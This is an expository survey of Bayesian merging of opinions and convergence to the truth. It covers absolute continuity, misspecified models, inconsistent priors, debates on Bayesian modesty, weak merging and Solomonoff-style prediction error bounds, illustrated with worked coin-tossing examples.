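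The proof starts with a single path and shows that two people's forecasts along it almost surely fail to converge. To show from this that the priors are singular, Miller and Sanchirico use Z_n, the ratio from the previous section of the probabilities that the two people gave to the history so far. Each toss multiplies Z_n by the ratio of their forecasts for the result that occurred. Z_n can converge to a positive number only if these factors approach 1, which they don't where the forecasts stay apart. Ann is certain that Z_n converges, so she is certain that it goes to zero. Ben gives that event probability zero, because the inverse ratio converges under his prior.

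"Genericity", in the paper's subtitle, therefore means probability 1 under some way of drawing priors at random, not the topological meaning that mathematicians often give the word. The result also depends on which populations one considers realistic. Suppose everyone takes the tosses to be independent with an unknown bias and has a Beta prior, with a and b varying from person to person within fixed limits. On every path, all their forecasts approach the observed share of heads. The forecasts bunch together and the variation dies out, so neither of Miller and Sanchirico's conditions holds, and these people come to agree. The theorem shows that Bayes' rule alone gives no reason to expect agreement, but not that people who share a way of thinking about a problem are unlikely to agree.

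Miller and Sanchirico accept that such shared restrictions can produce agreement, but they want theorists to justify them with evidence about how people actually form beliefs. They are not satisfied with the suggestion that everyone could choose from the same countable list of possibilities. A shared list would lead to absolute continuity, because it would be dogmatic not to give each item some weight. But people would first have to settle on one list out of uncountably many, and Miller and Sanchirico think this initial agreement would explain most of what theorists attribute to learning. They raise the same objection to assuming a grain of truth. In the 1990s, John Nachbar pointed out a further problem in repeated games, where a player's best response to the strategies on a list may not itself be on the list.

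The processes that a computer program can generate seem like a natural list. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can list them all. The Solomonoff prior gives every computable process a positive weight, with more weight for shorter programs, so its forecasts merge with those of any process on the list. But no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations to it lose the guarantee of convergence.

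An older argument by Hilary Putnam shows why. For any program that makes forecasts, one can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs whichever result the first gives the lower probability. The output is a computable sequence, yet the forecasts never give its next term a probability above one half. According to the paper, people can hope for convergence only if they share substantive assumptions about the world that go beyond computability.

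### Models that leave out the truth

So far the question has been whether each person takes the other's view seriously. Both may also have ruled out the truth. In 1966 Robert Berk showed what happens to a Bayesian in this position when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Under some technical conditions, the person's beliefs gather on the models that are least bad, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

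D(truth, model) = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of true probability × log(true probability / model's probability)

The divergence is zero if the model gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen. This is the right measure here because each observation changes the log-odds between two models, on average, by the difference between their divergences. Over many observations, the odds therefore increasingly favor the model with the smaller divergence.

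Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether a coin is type A or type B, and both start at even odds. They disagree about how often each type lands heads. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, a rate neither of them considered.

| | Chance of heads for type A | Divergence from the truth | Chance of heads for type B | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
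| Ben | 0.30 | 0.192 | 0.75 | 0.054 |

Type A is the less bad model for Ann, and type B is for Ben. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Ann's odds are about 4,700 to 1 for type A, while Ben's are about 980,000 to 1 for type B. More tosses make each of them more certain. Ann will keep giving heads a probability of about 0.5 and Ben about 0.75, although both can see that the share of heads is staying near 0.6.

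Either of them could notice that something is wrong. After 1,000 tosses, Ann would have seen about 600 heads when she would expect 500 under her preferred model, a gap of more than six standard deviations. But Bayes' rule only compares the models in a person's prior with one another, and Ann's alternative fits the data even worse. To fix this, she would have to add a model that her prior left out.

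Ann and Ben disagree because they consider different models, not because they weight the same models differently. If Ben adopted Ann's two models and started at a million to one in favor of type B, the data would still persuade him of type A. Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, prove a strong version of this kind of result for models with finitely many parameters. They call the parameter values on which beliefs concentrate "pseudotrue", and the true distribution determines these values. So people who share a set of models can usually expect to agree even if all of the models are wrong. For example, two people who are both certain that the tosses are independent will agree on a bias of one half while they watch a perfectly alternating sequence, and both will miss the pattern.

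There can also be several pseudotrue values, and then beliefs may not settle on any one of them. Ann's and Ben's beliefs about the fair coin never settled because the only two chances they had considered, 75% and 25%, were equally bad models of it.

### Open-minded priors that settle on a wrong answer

When there are finitely many outcomes, a person can learn the true distribution by giving some prior probability to every region around each possible distribution. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, shows that a Bayesian who observes independent rolls of an ordinary die will learn its true probabilities if and only if the prior gives positive weight to every neighborhood of them. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives a stronger result for dice with any finite number of sides. If everyone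 in a group gives enough weight to every reasonable region, their posteriors will concentrate near the observed frequencies at a common rate on every possible sequence of rolls, with no exceptions of probability zero.

With infinitely many outcomes, a prior that gives positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth can still lead to the wrong distribution. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) call a die with a side for every positive integer the simplest natural example. They write that it already shows all the paradoxes of inconsistency, which means that the posterior doesn't settle on the true distribution. Freedman had proved in 1963 that, if infinitely many sides have positive probability, then for any wrong distribution there is a prior that gives positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth, yet makes a person who uses it certain of that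 wrong distribution on almost every sequence of rolls.

A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Suppose each observation is the number of tosses a fair coin takes to produce its first head, so that 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has 1/4, 3 has 1/8, and so on. Ben gives half his prior to a wrong distribution, the one for a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. He spreads the other half over cut-off versions of the true distribution. Version k has the right proportions for the numbers from 1 to k but gives probability zero to anything larger. Version k gets arbitrarily close to the truth as k grows, so Ben's prior gives positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth. But the weight on version k falls extremely fast, in proportion to e^(−4^k).

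After 1,000 observations, the largest number so far is typically 10 or 11, which rules out all versions with an earlier cutoff. The data favor the truth over the wrong distribution by a factor of about 4/3 per observation, or roughly 10 to the power 125 after all 1,000. That is far too little to make up for the prior weight of version 10, which is around 10 to the power −455,000. More data make the problem worse, because each doubling of the number of observations doubles the exponent of the evidence but also raises the largest number by about one, which quadruples the exponent of the prior weight that the evidence has to overcome. So Ben becomes certain of the wrong distribution and gives the number 1 a probability of 1/4, although it comes up half the time.

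This is consistent with the theorems under which Bayesians are certain that they will learn the truth. Doob proved in 1949 that, wherever learning is possible, it happens for almost all values of the unknown parameter, with "almost all" measured by the person's own prior. Ben gives positive weight to each cut-off version but none to the exact truth, so the truth is one of the exceptions. Freedman considered Doob's theorem entirely satisfactory if nature picks the parameter by a random mechanism that the person knows. But if the parameter is fixed and the prior is a convenient way to calculate, it matters which values are exceptions.

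The failure can also prevent agreement. If Ann assumes that the numbers come from tossing some coin until it lands heads, with all biases equally likely, she will approach the right answer while Ben approaches the wrong one. According to Andrew Barron's published comments on the 1986 paper, Diaconis and Freedman show that consistency (converging on the right answer) is equivalent to a form of merging between posteriors.

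Freedman also studied how common inconsistency is, using the topological sense of "typical". A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses it, and meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every open set of distributions, but whose posterior converges to the true distribution only when that distribution belongs to a meagre set. In 1965 he showed that the pairs of a true distribution and a prior for which the posterior converges to the truth are also meagre among all such pairs.

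However, the set of truths in the first of these results, though meagre and so topologically negligible, has probability 1 under the prior in question, by Doob's theorem. We can't infer from either its topological size or its probability how often a statistician would choose a bad prior in practice, and nobody would pick Ben's weights in the example by accident.

Freedman traces the problem to the tails. A person has always seen only finitely many of the possible outcomes but must draw conclusions about all of them, so a strong prejudice about the unseen ones can outweigh the data. He gives a simple condition on the prior that limits this prejudice and guarantees learning. Fabius (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates*, extends most of Freedman's results from distributions on the whole numbers to distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

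"Tail-free" priors are also safe for independent draws from an unknown distribution on the integers. One can build such a prior by choosing at random the probability of 1, then the share of the remainder that goes to 2, then the share of what is left that goes to 3, and so on, with each choice independent of the others. But *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) proves that the guarantee can fail when a tail-free prior is mixed with a point mass, so that one particular distribution gets positive weight. This example is more worrying than Ben's because such a mixture is a natural way to express a favorite theory while leaving some room for alternatives.

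In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found a sufficient condition that still holds after this kind of mixing. A prior meets it if, for any positive Kullback–Leibler divergence, however small, it gives positive weight to the models within that divergence of the truth. Adding a point mass to such a prior scales down these weights but leaves them positive. Ben's prior doesn't meet the condition, because every cut-off version rules out numbers that do occur and therefore has infinite divergence.

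Standard priors can cause problems too. Suppose we estimate a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution. A common prior for that distribution is the Dirichlet, which generalizes the Beta prior to many outcomes. Diaconis and Freedman show that the resulting estimate can be inconsistent. Barron replies that the Dirichlet is a poor choice for this problem, because the mixture it produces gives the data an exponentially smaller likelihood than any model with independent observations does.

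## Whether rationality requires priors that merge

Bayesians have long answered the charge of subjectivity as Savage did, by saying that enough shared evidence will "wash out" differences between people's priors. Nielsen and Stewart quote two classic statements of this defence. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage called the merging of divergent opinions "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". In 1966 the philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions". The idea goes back at least to Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1877 that a scientific method must eventually bring everyone who uses it to the same conclusion.

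The defence works only if merging follows from requirements that we can fairly place on every scientist. Bayes' rule alone is not enough, because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also assumes absolute continuity.

### Whether anyone can demand absolute continuity

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require priors that merge. Absolute continuity is a relation between two priors, so a rule requiring it would need to specify which prior to compare Ann's with. No single prior can serve as the standard for everyone, as the previous section showed. Even if Ann and Ben both met a common standard, they could still disagree forever. Suppose the standard is the prior that treats all biases of a coin as equally likely. Ann spreads her probability evenly over biases below one half, and Ben spreads his evenly over biases above one half. Both priors are absolutely continuous with respect to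 the standard, but each person is certain of something the other gives probability zero.

Other proposed rules for priors do little to ensure merging. Many philosophers advise against giving probability zero to anything possible, but nobody can follow this advice for infinite sequences of tosses. The Principal Principle tells people to match their probabilities to the objective chances they know about. Nielsen and Stewart reply that known chances usually settle only small parts of a prior, so absolute continuity can easily fail elsewhere.

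In 1992 the philosopher of science John Earman considered a different reply, although he was sceptical about merging results. On this view, decisions about zero priors may "help to define scientific communities", so that people who disagree about what is possible belong to different communities. Nielsen and Stewart think this comes close to begging the question. If members of a community agree by definition about which events have probability zero, nobody can discover that real communities agree about this.

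Their objection is right if the question is whether working scientists satisfy the condition. As a definition, Earman's suggestion is at least coherent, because if Ann and Ben agree about which events have probability zero, and so do Ben and a third person, then Ann and the third person agree too. But suppose two statisticians have the same smooth prior over a coin's bias, except that one reserves 1% for the coin being exactly fair. That statistician gives probability 0.01 to the share of heads tending to exactly one half, and the other gives it zero. They would belong to different communities under Earman's definition, although they could easily be colleagues who work on the same data. To defend the objectivity of science, one would need to identify communities in some other way and then check whether their members' priors assign probability zero to the same events.

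Cisewski and colleagues, adapting an idea of the philosopher Isaac Levi, propose that people can bring about agreement themselves if each member of a group replaces their prior with a weighted average of everyone's priors. The weight on each rival's view can be tiny as long as it is positive. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben could never agree because she was certain that a coin's chance of heads was 0.5 and he was certain it was 0.6. Suppose each now gives 1% weight to the other's view. After 300 heads in 500 tosses, Ann's odds are about 240 to 1 in favor of 0.6, and Ben is even more confident of it.

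This works for any finite group, and for an infinite one whose members can be listed. But Bayes' rule does not require Ann to make the change, and she makes it before seeing any evidence. She also stops treating the tosses as independent, since each head now makes the 0.6 coin slightly more probable, and therefore the next head too. If both were wrong about the coin, pooling would help them agree but would not help them find the truth.

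Cisewski and colleagues define an opinion as less modest the smaller the community of rival opinions with which shared evidence could reconcile it. For example, someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon can reach agreement only with a few people who are similarly pessimistic. The size of the community also affects what kind of agreement one can expect. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1990 that if a community consists of finitely many priors that agree on which events have probability zero, together with all their weighted averages, everyone's forecasts almost surely merge at a common rate. For some larger communities, only a weaker kind of merging holds, in which large gaps between forecasts become improbable, and for others even that can fail.

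Nielsen and Stewart ask which priors this proposal covers, how much evidence it needs, and whether agreement is certain or only almost sure. They see two ways to respond to their results. One can keep the Bayesian standard of rationality and give up the idea that shared evidence must resolve disagreements, or restrict the permissible priors substantially. The second option needs an independent argument for the restrictions, and pooling provides one only for people who already accept that they should give their rivals' opinions some weight.

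### Certainty about one's own success

Even when Ann and Ben satisfy absolute continuity, the guarantee of merging comes from their own priors. Glymour's complaint was that such theorems show only that Bayesians are certain they will succeed. Earman wrote that "almost surely" sometimes hides unpleasant facts. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), makes a stronger objection about a single person's convergence to the truth. He argues that the theorems count against Bayesianism because they imply that people may not admit that they might fail.

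Suppose Ann watches an endless series of coin tosses and wants to know whether heads will eventually stop. No finite number of tosses can settle this. She gives probability 1/2 to the coin being fair forever. She divides the other half among the points at which heads might stop, giving 1/4 to tails on every toss from the first on, 1/8 to tails on every toss from the second on, and so on. She assumes the tosses before that point are fair. A long run of tails makes her think that heads have stopped, but if she then sees another head, she doubts that they ever will.

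One can construct a sequence that keeps her changing her mind forever. It has a head on toss 1, then just enough tails to raise her probability above one half, then another head, and so on.

| Toss with a head | Her probability, just after it, that heads will stop | Number of tails that follow | Her probability after those tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 11 | 0.57 |
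| 22 | 0.0000002 | 23 | 0.57 |

Heads never stop in this sequence, but Ann repeatedly returns to thinking that they have probably stopped. Her prior gives this kind of failure probability zero because, if the coin stays fair, runs of tails this long become unlikely so quickly that she is certain only finitely many will occur.

Belot proves that something similar happens with every prior, for this question and others like it, such as whether a sequence ends up repeating itself. For every prior, there are infinitely many sequences on which the person never settles on the right answer, and changing the prior to handle some of them creates new failures. If no finite amount of data can settle a person's opinion for good, that person fails on every sequence outside a meagre set, so failure is typical in the topological sense. Belot objects that Bayesians must give probability zero to their own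 failure, however hard they know the problem to be. He doesn't blame them for failing, since any other method would also fail on some sequences.

Belot anticipates two replies. A Bayesian might dismiss the failures as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like the hypothesis that all experience is a dream. But observation will eventually rule out every false hypothesis about the sequence, which it usually can't do for sceptical scenarios. A Bayesian might instead forbid priors like Ann's, but Belot thinks it would be strange if rationality required this. Someone who studies a physical system that may be chaotic or periodic has good reason never to treat the question as closed, because chaotic behavior can look periodic for a long time.

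Simon Huttegger replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that most of the worry disappears if we treat convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. In the example, Ann can say before the first toss that she has a 1.8% chance of being on the wrong side of one half after ten tosses. After any later toss, that chance is smaller but still positive. This modesty is reasonable, and people only ever have finitely many observations. However, the 1.8% also comes from her own prior, so it doesn't account for the possibility that her prior is bad.

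Cisewski and colleagues argue against using topology to judge modesty. They read Belot as holding that a modest person should not give probability 1 to any meagre set and, more strictly, should give every meagre set probability 0. But the sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, so anyone who is sure that a coin is fair breaks the first rule. The second rule is worse because it would force people to be dogmatic. They would have to be certain that the share of heads will swing forever between values arbitrarily close to 0 and values arbitrarily close to 1, and no evidence could change this opinion.

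This is a good reason not to measure modesty by topological size, but Cisewski and colleagues acknowledge that Belot never states the two rules explicitly. Part of his complaint doesn't depend on them. Ann must assign probability zero to never settling on the right answer, and this would still be true if the sequences on which she fails were topologically rare.

### Giving up countable additivity

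In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) calls a person epistemically humble if they are not certain that their opinions will converge to the truth, given suitable evidence. He argues that Belot's objection fails against Bayesians who do not require countable additivity. Savage's axioms don't require it either.

Cisewski and colleagues describe Elga's example, in which a person thinks a coin is equally likely to be either of two types. The first type behaves like a coin with a 10% chance of heads in every finite run of tosses, but its long-run share of heads is 90%. The second does the reverse. Countable additivity rules this out, because it makes the probabilities of finite runs determine those of the long run. Without it, we can imagine that each type of coin changes its bias at some date, though every particular date has probability zero.

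If about 90% of the tosses so far were heads, this person is nearly certain that the long-run share will be 10%. But if the long-run share is 10%, the observed share must eventually settle near 10%, and the person will then be nearly certain that the long-run share is 90%. Elga concludes that the person's opinions converge to the wrong answer. Cisewski and colleagues reply that the person never expects to see this happen. After any number of tosses, the person is certain that the shift in the observed share is still to come, and so expects to be right.

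Both descriptions are accurate. The person is nearly certain of being right on any given date far enough ahead, but also certain that from some date on they will always be wrong. Countable additivity would rule out this combination. Belot wanted the ordinary modesty of accepting that a sensible method might fail, and this combination is not much like that.

Cisewski and colleagues also consider a variant in which both coins look fair in every finite run. The person then stays at 1/2 forever, whatever the tosses show, and so is humble but can't learn anything about the question. Without countable additivity, two people can even foresee that any data they share will make them increasingly certain of opposite hypotheses. Gong et al. argue that Elga's proposal and a later one by Nielsen and Stewart support "deceptive" opinions, which approach certainty in a false hypothesis, and that such opinions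 are not modest.

Pomatto and colleagues found a practical reason to care about which priors merge. Suppose Bob claims to be an expert and announces probabilities for an endless sequence of heads and tails. Alice wants a test that an honest expert has, say, at least a 99% chance of passing, but that can expose an impostor. If experts report honestly, she can test any opinion by choosing an event that has a very low probability under it and rejecting the opinion if the event occurs. But an impostor may choose what to announce, perhaps at random, to pass the test.

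They show that Alice can succeed if experts may announce only opinions with the "Blackwell–Dubins property", meaning that the opinion merges with every other that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. She can pick one sequence in advance, such as all heads, and reject Bob once the data have matched it for so long that the match had a probability below 1% under his announced opinion. This takes seven heads in a row if he says that the coin is fair, and 44 if he says that the chance of heads is 0.9. If he chooses between these two announcements at random, she will reject him after 44 heads in a row whichever he makes.

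The method breaks down if Bob may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow. He could say that the coin will land heads until some unknown date and be fair afterwards, and give each date probability zero. This gives every finite run of heads probability 1, so Alice cannot reject him for any such run without also rejecting an honest expert who holds this opinion. A similar opinion exists for every other sequence. Pomatto and colleagues prove that for every test that honest experts are likely to pass, Bob has a random strategy that is almost as likely to pass, whatever the data.

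Someone who has to judge experts who may be bluffing therefore has a reason to prefer opinions that merge. Countable additivity is sufficient for merging, but some opinions that lack it also merge. The result does not explain why two people's priors should agree on what is possible, so it does not answer Nielsen and Stewart's first objection.

### When the evidence itself is uncertain

All these results assume that people learn each observation with certainty. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for cases where they do not. Suppose Ann and Ben watch a toss in poor light, and each ends up 80% sure that it was heads. Under Jeffrey's rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is

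0.8 × its probability given heads + 0.2 × its probability given tails

In the original example, seeing a head clearly raised Ann's probability from 0.9 to 0.96 and Ben's from 0.1 to 0.25. Seeing one dimly raises them only to 0.92 and 0.21.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to evidence that is "uncertain but solid", where both people end up with the same probabilities for what they observed. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, set out the additional conditions this extension needs. First, events with a very small prior probability must stay improbable, and the same bound must apply at every stage. Second, people's present probabilities for what they will observe must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Stewart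 and Nielsen prove that the result also holds for a whole community made up of finitely many priors and their weighted averages, if every pair meets the conditions.

Merging generally fails for what Huttegger calls "fluid" evidence. With such evidence, a glimpse of the coin multiplies each person's odds by some factor, so the resulting probability depends on what they thought before. Before the toss, Ann gives heads a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.3. If the glimpse multiplies both their odds by 4, Ann becomes 90% sure she saw heads, but Ben only 63% sure. Their priors now affect what they think they observed as well as what they infer from it. Huttegger concludes that consensus nearly always emerges in some important special cases, but that in many others rational people can be expected to keep disagreeing.

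## How quickly predictions draw together

Merging concerns the whole infinite future, so a disagreement that no finite amount of data could settle is enough to prevent it. Suppose Ben is certain that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, while Ann considers all biases equally likely. Ben gives probability 1 to the share of heads tending to exactly 0.7, and Ann gives it probability 0. No number of tosses changes either value, so the total variation distance between their forecasts of the infinite future is always 1, as QuantEcon shows.

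If Ben is right about the coin, however, their forecasts of the next toss become almost equal. Ben always gives heads a probability of 0.7, and Ann's probability follows the observed share of heads. The table gives the distance between their forecasts for stretches of different lengths.

| Tosses they forecast | Distance after 70 heads in 100 tosses | Distance after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses |
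|---|---|---|
| the next one | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| the next 10 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| the next 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| the next 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| all | 1 | 1 |

For forecasts of any fixed number of future tosses, the distance goes to zero as the data come in. But at any given time, the distance is still close to 1 for forecasts that cover enough future tosses. After 100 tosses, Ann's estimate of the bias still has a standard deviation of about 0.045. This uncertainty hardly affects her forecast of the next ten tosses, but it greatly affects her forecast of the share of heads in the next 10,000.

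This example shows how little the "polarization" in Nielsen and Stewart's law can mean in practice. Ann and Ben disagree completely about one event, but nobody will ever be able to settle a bet on it. Total variation over the whole future doesn't distinguish them from the two people who were certain of chances of 0.5 and 0.6, who are also at distance 1 but whose forecasts of the next toss never draw together.

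Only Ben expects the agreement in the table. Ann is certain that the share of heads will tend to some number other than 0.7, and she expects Ben's forecasts to end up 0.29 away from hers on average.

### Weak and almost weak merging

*Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1994) proposed a standard that fits such cases. Ann's prior P weakly merges with Q if, for every fixed k, the distance between their forecasts of the next k observations goes to zero with probability 1 according to Q. Q can again be Ben's prior or the true process. *Merging with a set of probability measures* (Noguchi, 2015) states that checking k = 1 is enough. The motive for weak merging came from game theory. Players who discount future payoffs don't need accurate forecasts of the infinite future, so weak merging is enough for them to learn to play a Nash equilibrium.

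Absolute continuity is sufficient for weak merging, because the next k observations are part of the whole future. The coin of bias 0.7 shows that it isn't necessary. A theorem that Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev proved in 1977 shows what separates the two standards. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, give the version for sequences of heads and tails in which both priors give every finite history positive probability. Q is then absolutely continuous with respect to P exactly when Q is certain that the squared gaps between the next-toss forecasts have a finite sum. (They measure the gap by Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. For forecasts that are close together and not near 0 or 1, its square is roughly proportional to the square of the ordinary gap.)

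For the whole-future forecasts to merge, the next-toss forecasts have to approach each other fast enough that their squared gaps have a finite sum. When Ben is certain of 0.7 and Ann has the uniform prior, the squared gap after n tosses is typically about 0.21/n. The sum of 1/n grows without limit, so their whole-future forecasts never merge. When two people both have Beta priors, the gap between their next-toss forecasts is of order 1/n. Its square is of order 1/n², which has a finite sum, so their whole-future forecasts do merge.

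QuantEcon has a similar example in which nobody learns anything. Two people forecast a series of independent measurements with the same normally distributed error. One expects an average of 0 for every measurement, and the other expects 2/√m for measurement number m. After 100 measurements, their forecasts of the next one are 0.08 apart, but their forecasts of the whole future are 1 apart. If the second person expects 2/m instead, the two distances are 0.008 and 0.08. In both versions, the forecasts of the next measurement approach each other only because the second person assumed from the start that the average would shrink toward 0.

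The uniform prior weakly merges with every possible bias of a coin, although, as earlier sections showed, no prior can merge with all of them. Noguchi characterizes the sets of processes with which a single prior can weakly merge, using conditioning rules. A conditioning rule sorts all possible histories into finitely many classes, such as "the last toss was heads" and "the last toss was tails", and a process fits the rule if its probabilities for the next outcome are nearly the same after every history in a class. One prior can weakly merge with every process in a set if and only if a countable list of such rules eventually describes each of them to any desired accuracy. For example, a single prior can learn to predict all processes in which the next outcome depends only on the last k outcomes, for every k. It forecasts from the observed frequencies within each class and moves to finer classes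 as data accumulate. No prior can learn to predict every process, though, and the randomly filled trees that Miller and Sanchirico studied do not even weakly merge with one another.

An even weaker standard allows errors that continue forever but become rare. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin except on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which always land heads. Someone certain that every toss is fair will be off by 0.5 on each of these special tosses, so weak merging fails, but only 20 of the first million tosses are special. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, call the weaker standard almost weak merging. It requires that, for any tolerance, the forecasts are within that tolerance at a set of dates whose share of all dates tends to 1. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for it and show that it holds in many cases without absolute continuity. One sufficient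 condition is that the prior is "diffused around" the true process.

These definitions concern only the limit, but QuantEcon also calculates rates for a pair of Beta priors. Two people in its simulation initially give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts of the next toss differ by 0.064 after 100 tosses, 0.007 after 1,000 and 0.0007 after 10,000. Their whole-future distance averages 0.52, 0.18 and 0.06 after the same numbers of tosses. Ten times as much data reduces the gap between next-toss forecasts about tenfold, but the whole-future distance only about threefold.

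The speed also depends on the coin. In another simulation, QuantEcon draws 80 coins from the prior of the person who expects few heads. After 2,000 tosses, the average distance is still 0.30. The distance shrinks most slowly for coins that land heads less than 0.4% of the time, which the other person had considered extremely unlikely.

### A bound on the total error

There is a more general guarantee for people whose priors contain a grain of truth. Suppose Ann's prior P gives weight ε to the true process Q. Every history then satisfies

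P(history) ≥ ε × Q(history)

because the true process alone contributes that much to Ann's probability. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

ln [Q(history) / P(history)] ≤ ln(1/ε)

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the left-hand side is a sum with one term per observation. The expected value of each term, under the true process, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Ann's forecast from the truth at that step. It follows that

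expected sum of all one-step divergences ≤ ln(1/ε)

The argument is standard in universal prediction, the theory Ray Solomonoff founded. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the step from the sum to a single logarithm, and *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states the resulting bound for any countable list of processes that includes the true one.

If Ann gives the true process a weight of 0.001, the expected total divergence between the true forecasts and hers is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, over the infinite future. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared total variation distance between two forecasts is at most half their divergence, so a forecast more than 0.1 away from the true one adds at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the total. The expected number of such forecasts is at most 6.9/0.02, or about 345. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*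 counts large errors in the same way, starting from a bound on the sum of squared errors.

The result holds however the observations depend on one another and whatever Ann's other hypotheses are. Lowering her initial probability for the truth to one in a million only doubles the maximum, to about 690.

The bound of 345 applies to Ann's average number of misses, so she could miss more often if she is unlucky. The probability of more than 3,450 misses is at most 10%, because a quantity that is never negative can exceed ten times its average at most a tenth of the time. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, prove tighter bounds on the probability of a large total error.

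The bound can also be close to what happens. Suppose Ann gives probability 0.999 to a coin being fair and 0.001 to it having a 60% chance of heads, and the 60% chance is correct. Each toss then adds 0.020 on average to the log-odds in favor of the truth. The odds take about 350 tosses on average to become even, and for most of that time her forecasts are off by almost 0.1. More generally, *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that error bounds of this kind are tight for some sets of processes, so nobody can improve them for all cases at once.

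A prior with no grain of truth can still predict well for a long time. With the uniform prior and a coin of bias 0.7, the expected sum of divergences is about 2.8 after 1,000 tosses and 6.3 after a million. Both are below 6.9, the upper bound for a prior that gives the exact truth a weight of 0.001. The sum eventually passes any limit, but it grows only about as fast as half the logarithm of the number of tosses, so the average divergence per toss goes to zero.

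Huttegger and colleagues use summed divergences to show more precisely where "almost surely" results can fail. They consider priors that a computer can calculate, and compare each one with all rivals whose expected total divergence from it is finite. The sequences on which the sum stays finite for every such rival are exactly the "Martin-Löf random" ones. These sequences pass every test that a program can run for patterns to which the prior gives probability zero. In this setting, the exceptions to weak merging are therefore the sequences that violate some checkable statistical law that the prior implies.

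### Errors that come late

The bound limits how many large errors Ann will make, but not when she will make them. Suppose she assigns probability 0.999 to a coin staying fair forever and 0.001 to a mechanism that behaves like a fair coin for 10,000 tosses and then produces heads 90% of the time. Ben is certain that the mechanism is there, and he is right.

For the first 10,000 tosses, Ann and Ben both give heads a probability of one half. Each outcome has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and Ann learns nothing about the mechanism. On the next toss, Ben's forecast jumps to 0.9, while Ann's is 0.5004. She then learns quickly, because each toss adds 0.37 on average to the log-odds, and the odds reach even after about 19 tosses. The whole error of 6.9 comes after the switch. The bound and the total error would be the same if the switch came after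 ten million tosses.

Ann and Ben's first 10,000 forecasts are identical, but this is no evidence that they will continue to agree. The total variation distance between their predictions for the whole future is 0.999 from the start, so it is more informative here than any comparison of next-toss forecasts.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* extends the bound to errors still to come by starting the sum at a later date and replacing the likelihood ratio with its value given the past. Ann's expected future error is then at most ln(1/w), where w is her current probability for the true process. Once evidence has raised w to 0.99, the remaining total is at most about 0.01. In the late-switch example, w stays at 0.001 for 10,000 tosses, so the bound does not fall during that time. But Ann would have to know which process is true to calculate how much error remains.

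The date of the switch matters more if she is unsure of it. Suppose she spreads the 0.001 over all possible dates, with half of it on the first, a quarter on the second, and so on. The weight on a switch after 10,000 tosses is so small that the bound rises to more than 6,900, which is too large to be useful. If she instead makes the weights proportional to 1/(T(T + 1)) for date T, the bound is only about 25. Both priors are open-minded in that they exclude no date.

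### How much evidence two people need

If two people consider the same two hypotheses and agree on how probable each observation is under each one, it is easy to calculate how much evidence will bring their probabilities close together. Suppose Ann gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171 in its favor raises Ben's probability to 0.95 and Ann's to 0.9994. Their probabilities are now just within 0.05 of each other, but the gap between their log-odds has not changed.

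Eight observations are enough if each favors the hypothesis by a factor of 2, since 2⁸ is 256. With a factor of 1.2, it takes 29. These figures assume that every observation favors the hypothesis, which is unlikely when the evidence is weak. If each observation can favor either side by the same factor, some will favor the wrong side and cancel others.

| Factor per observation | Observations needed if all agree | Average number needed if some point the wrong way |
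|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 1.2 | 29 | 319 |
| 1.05 | 106 | 4,346 |

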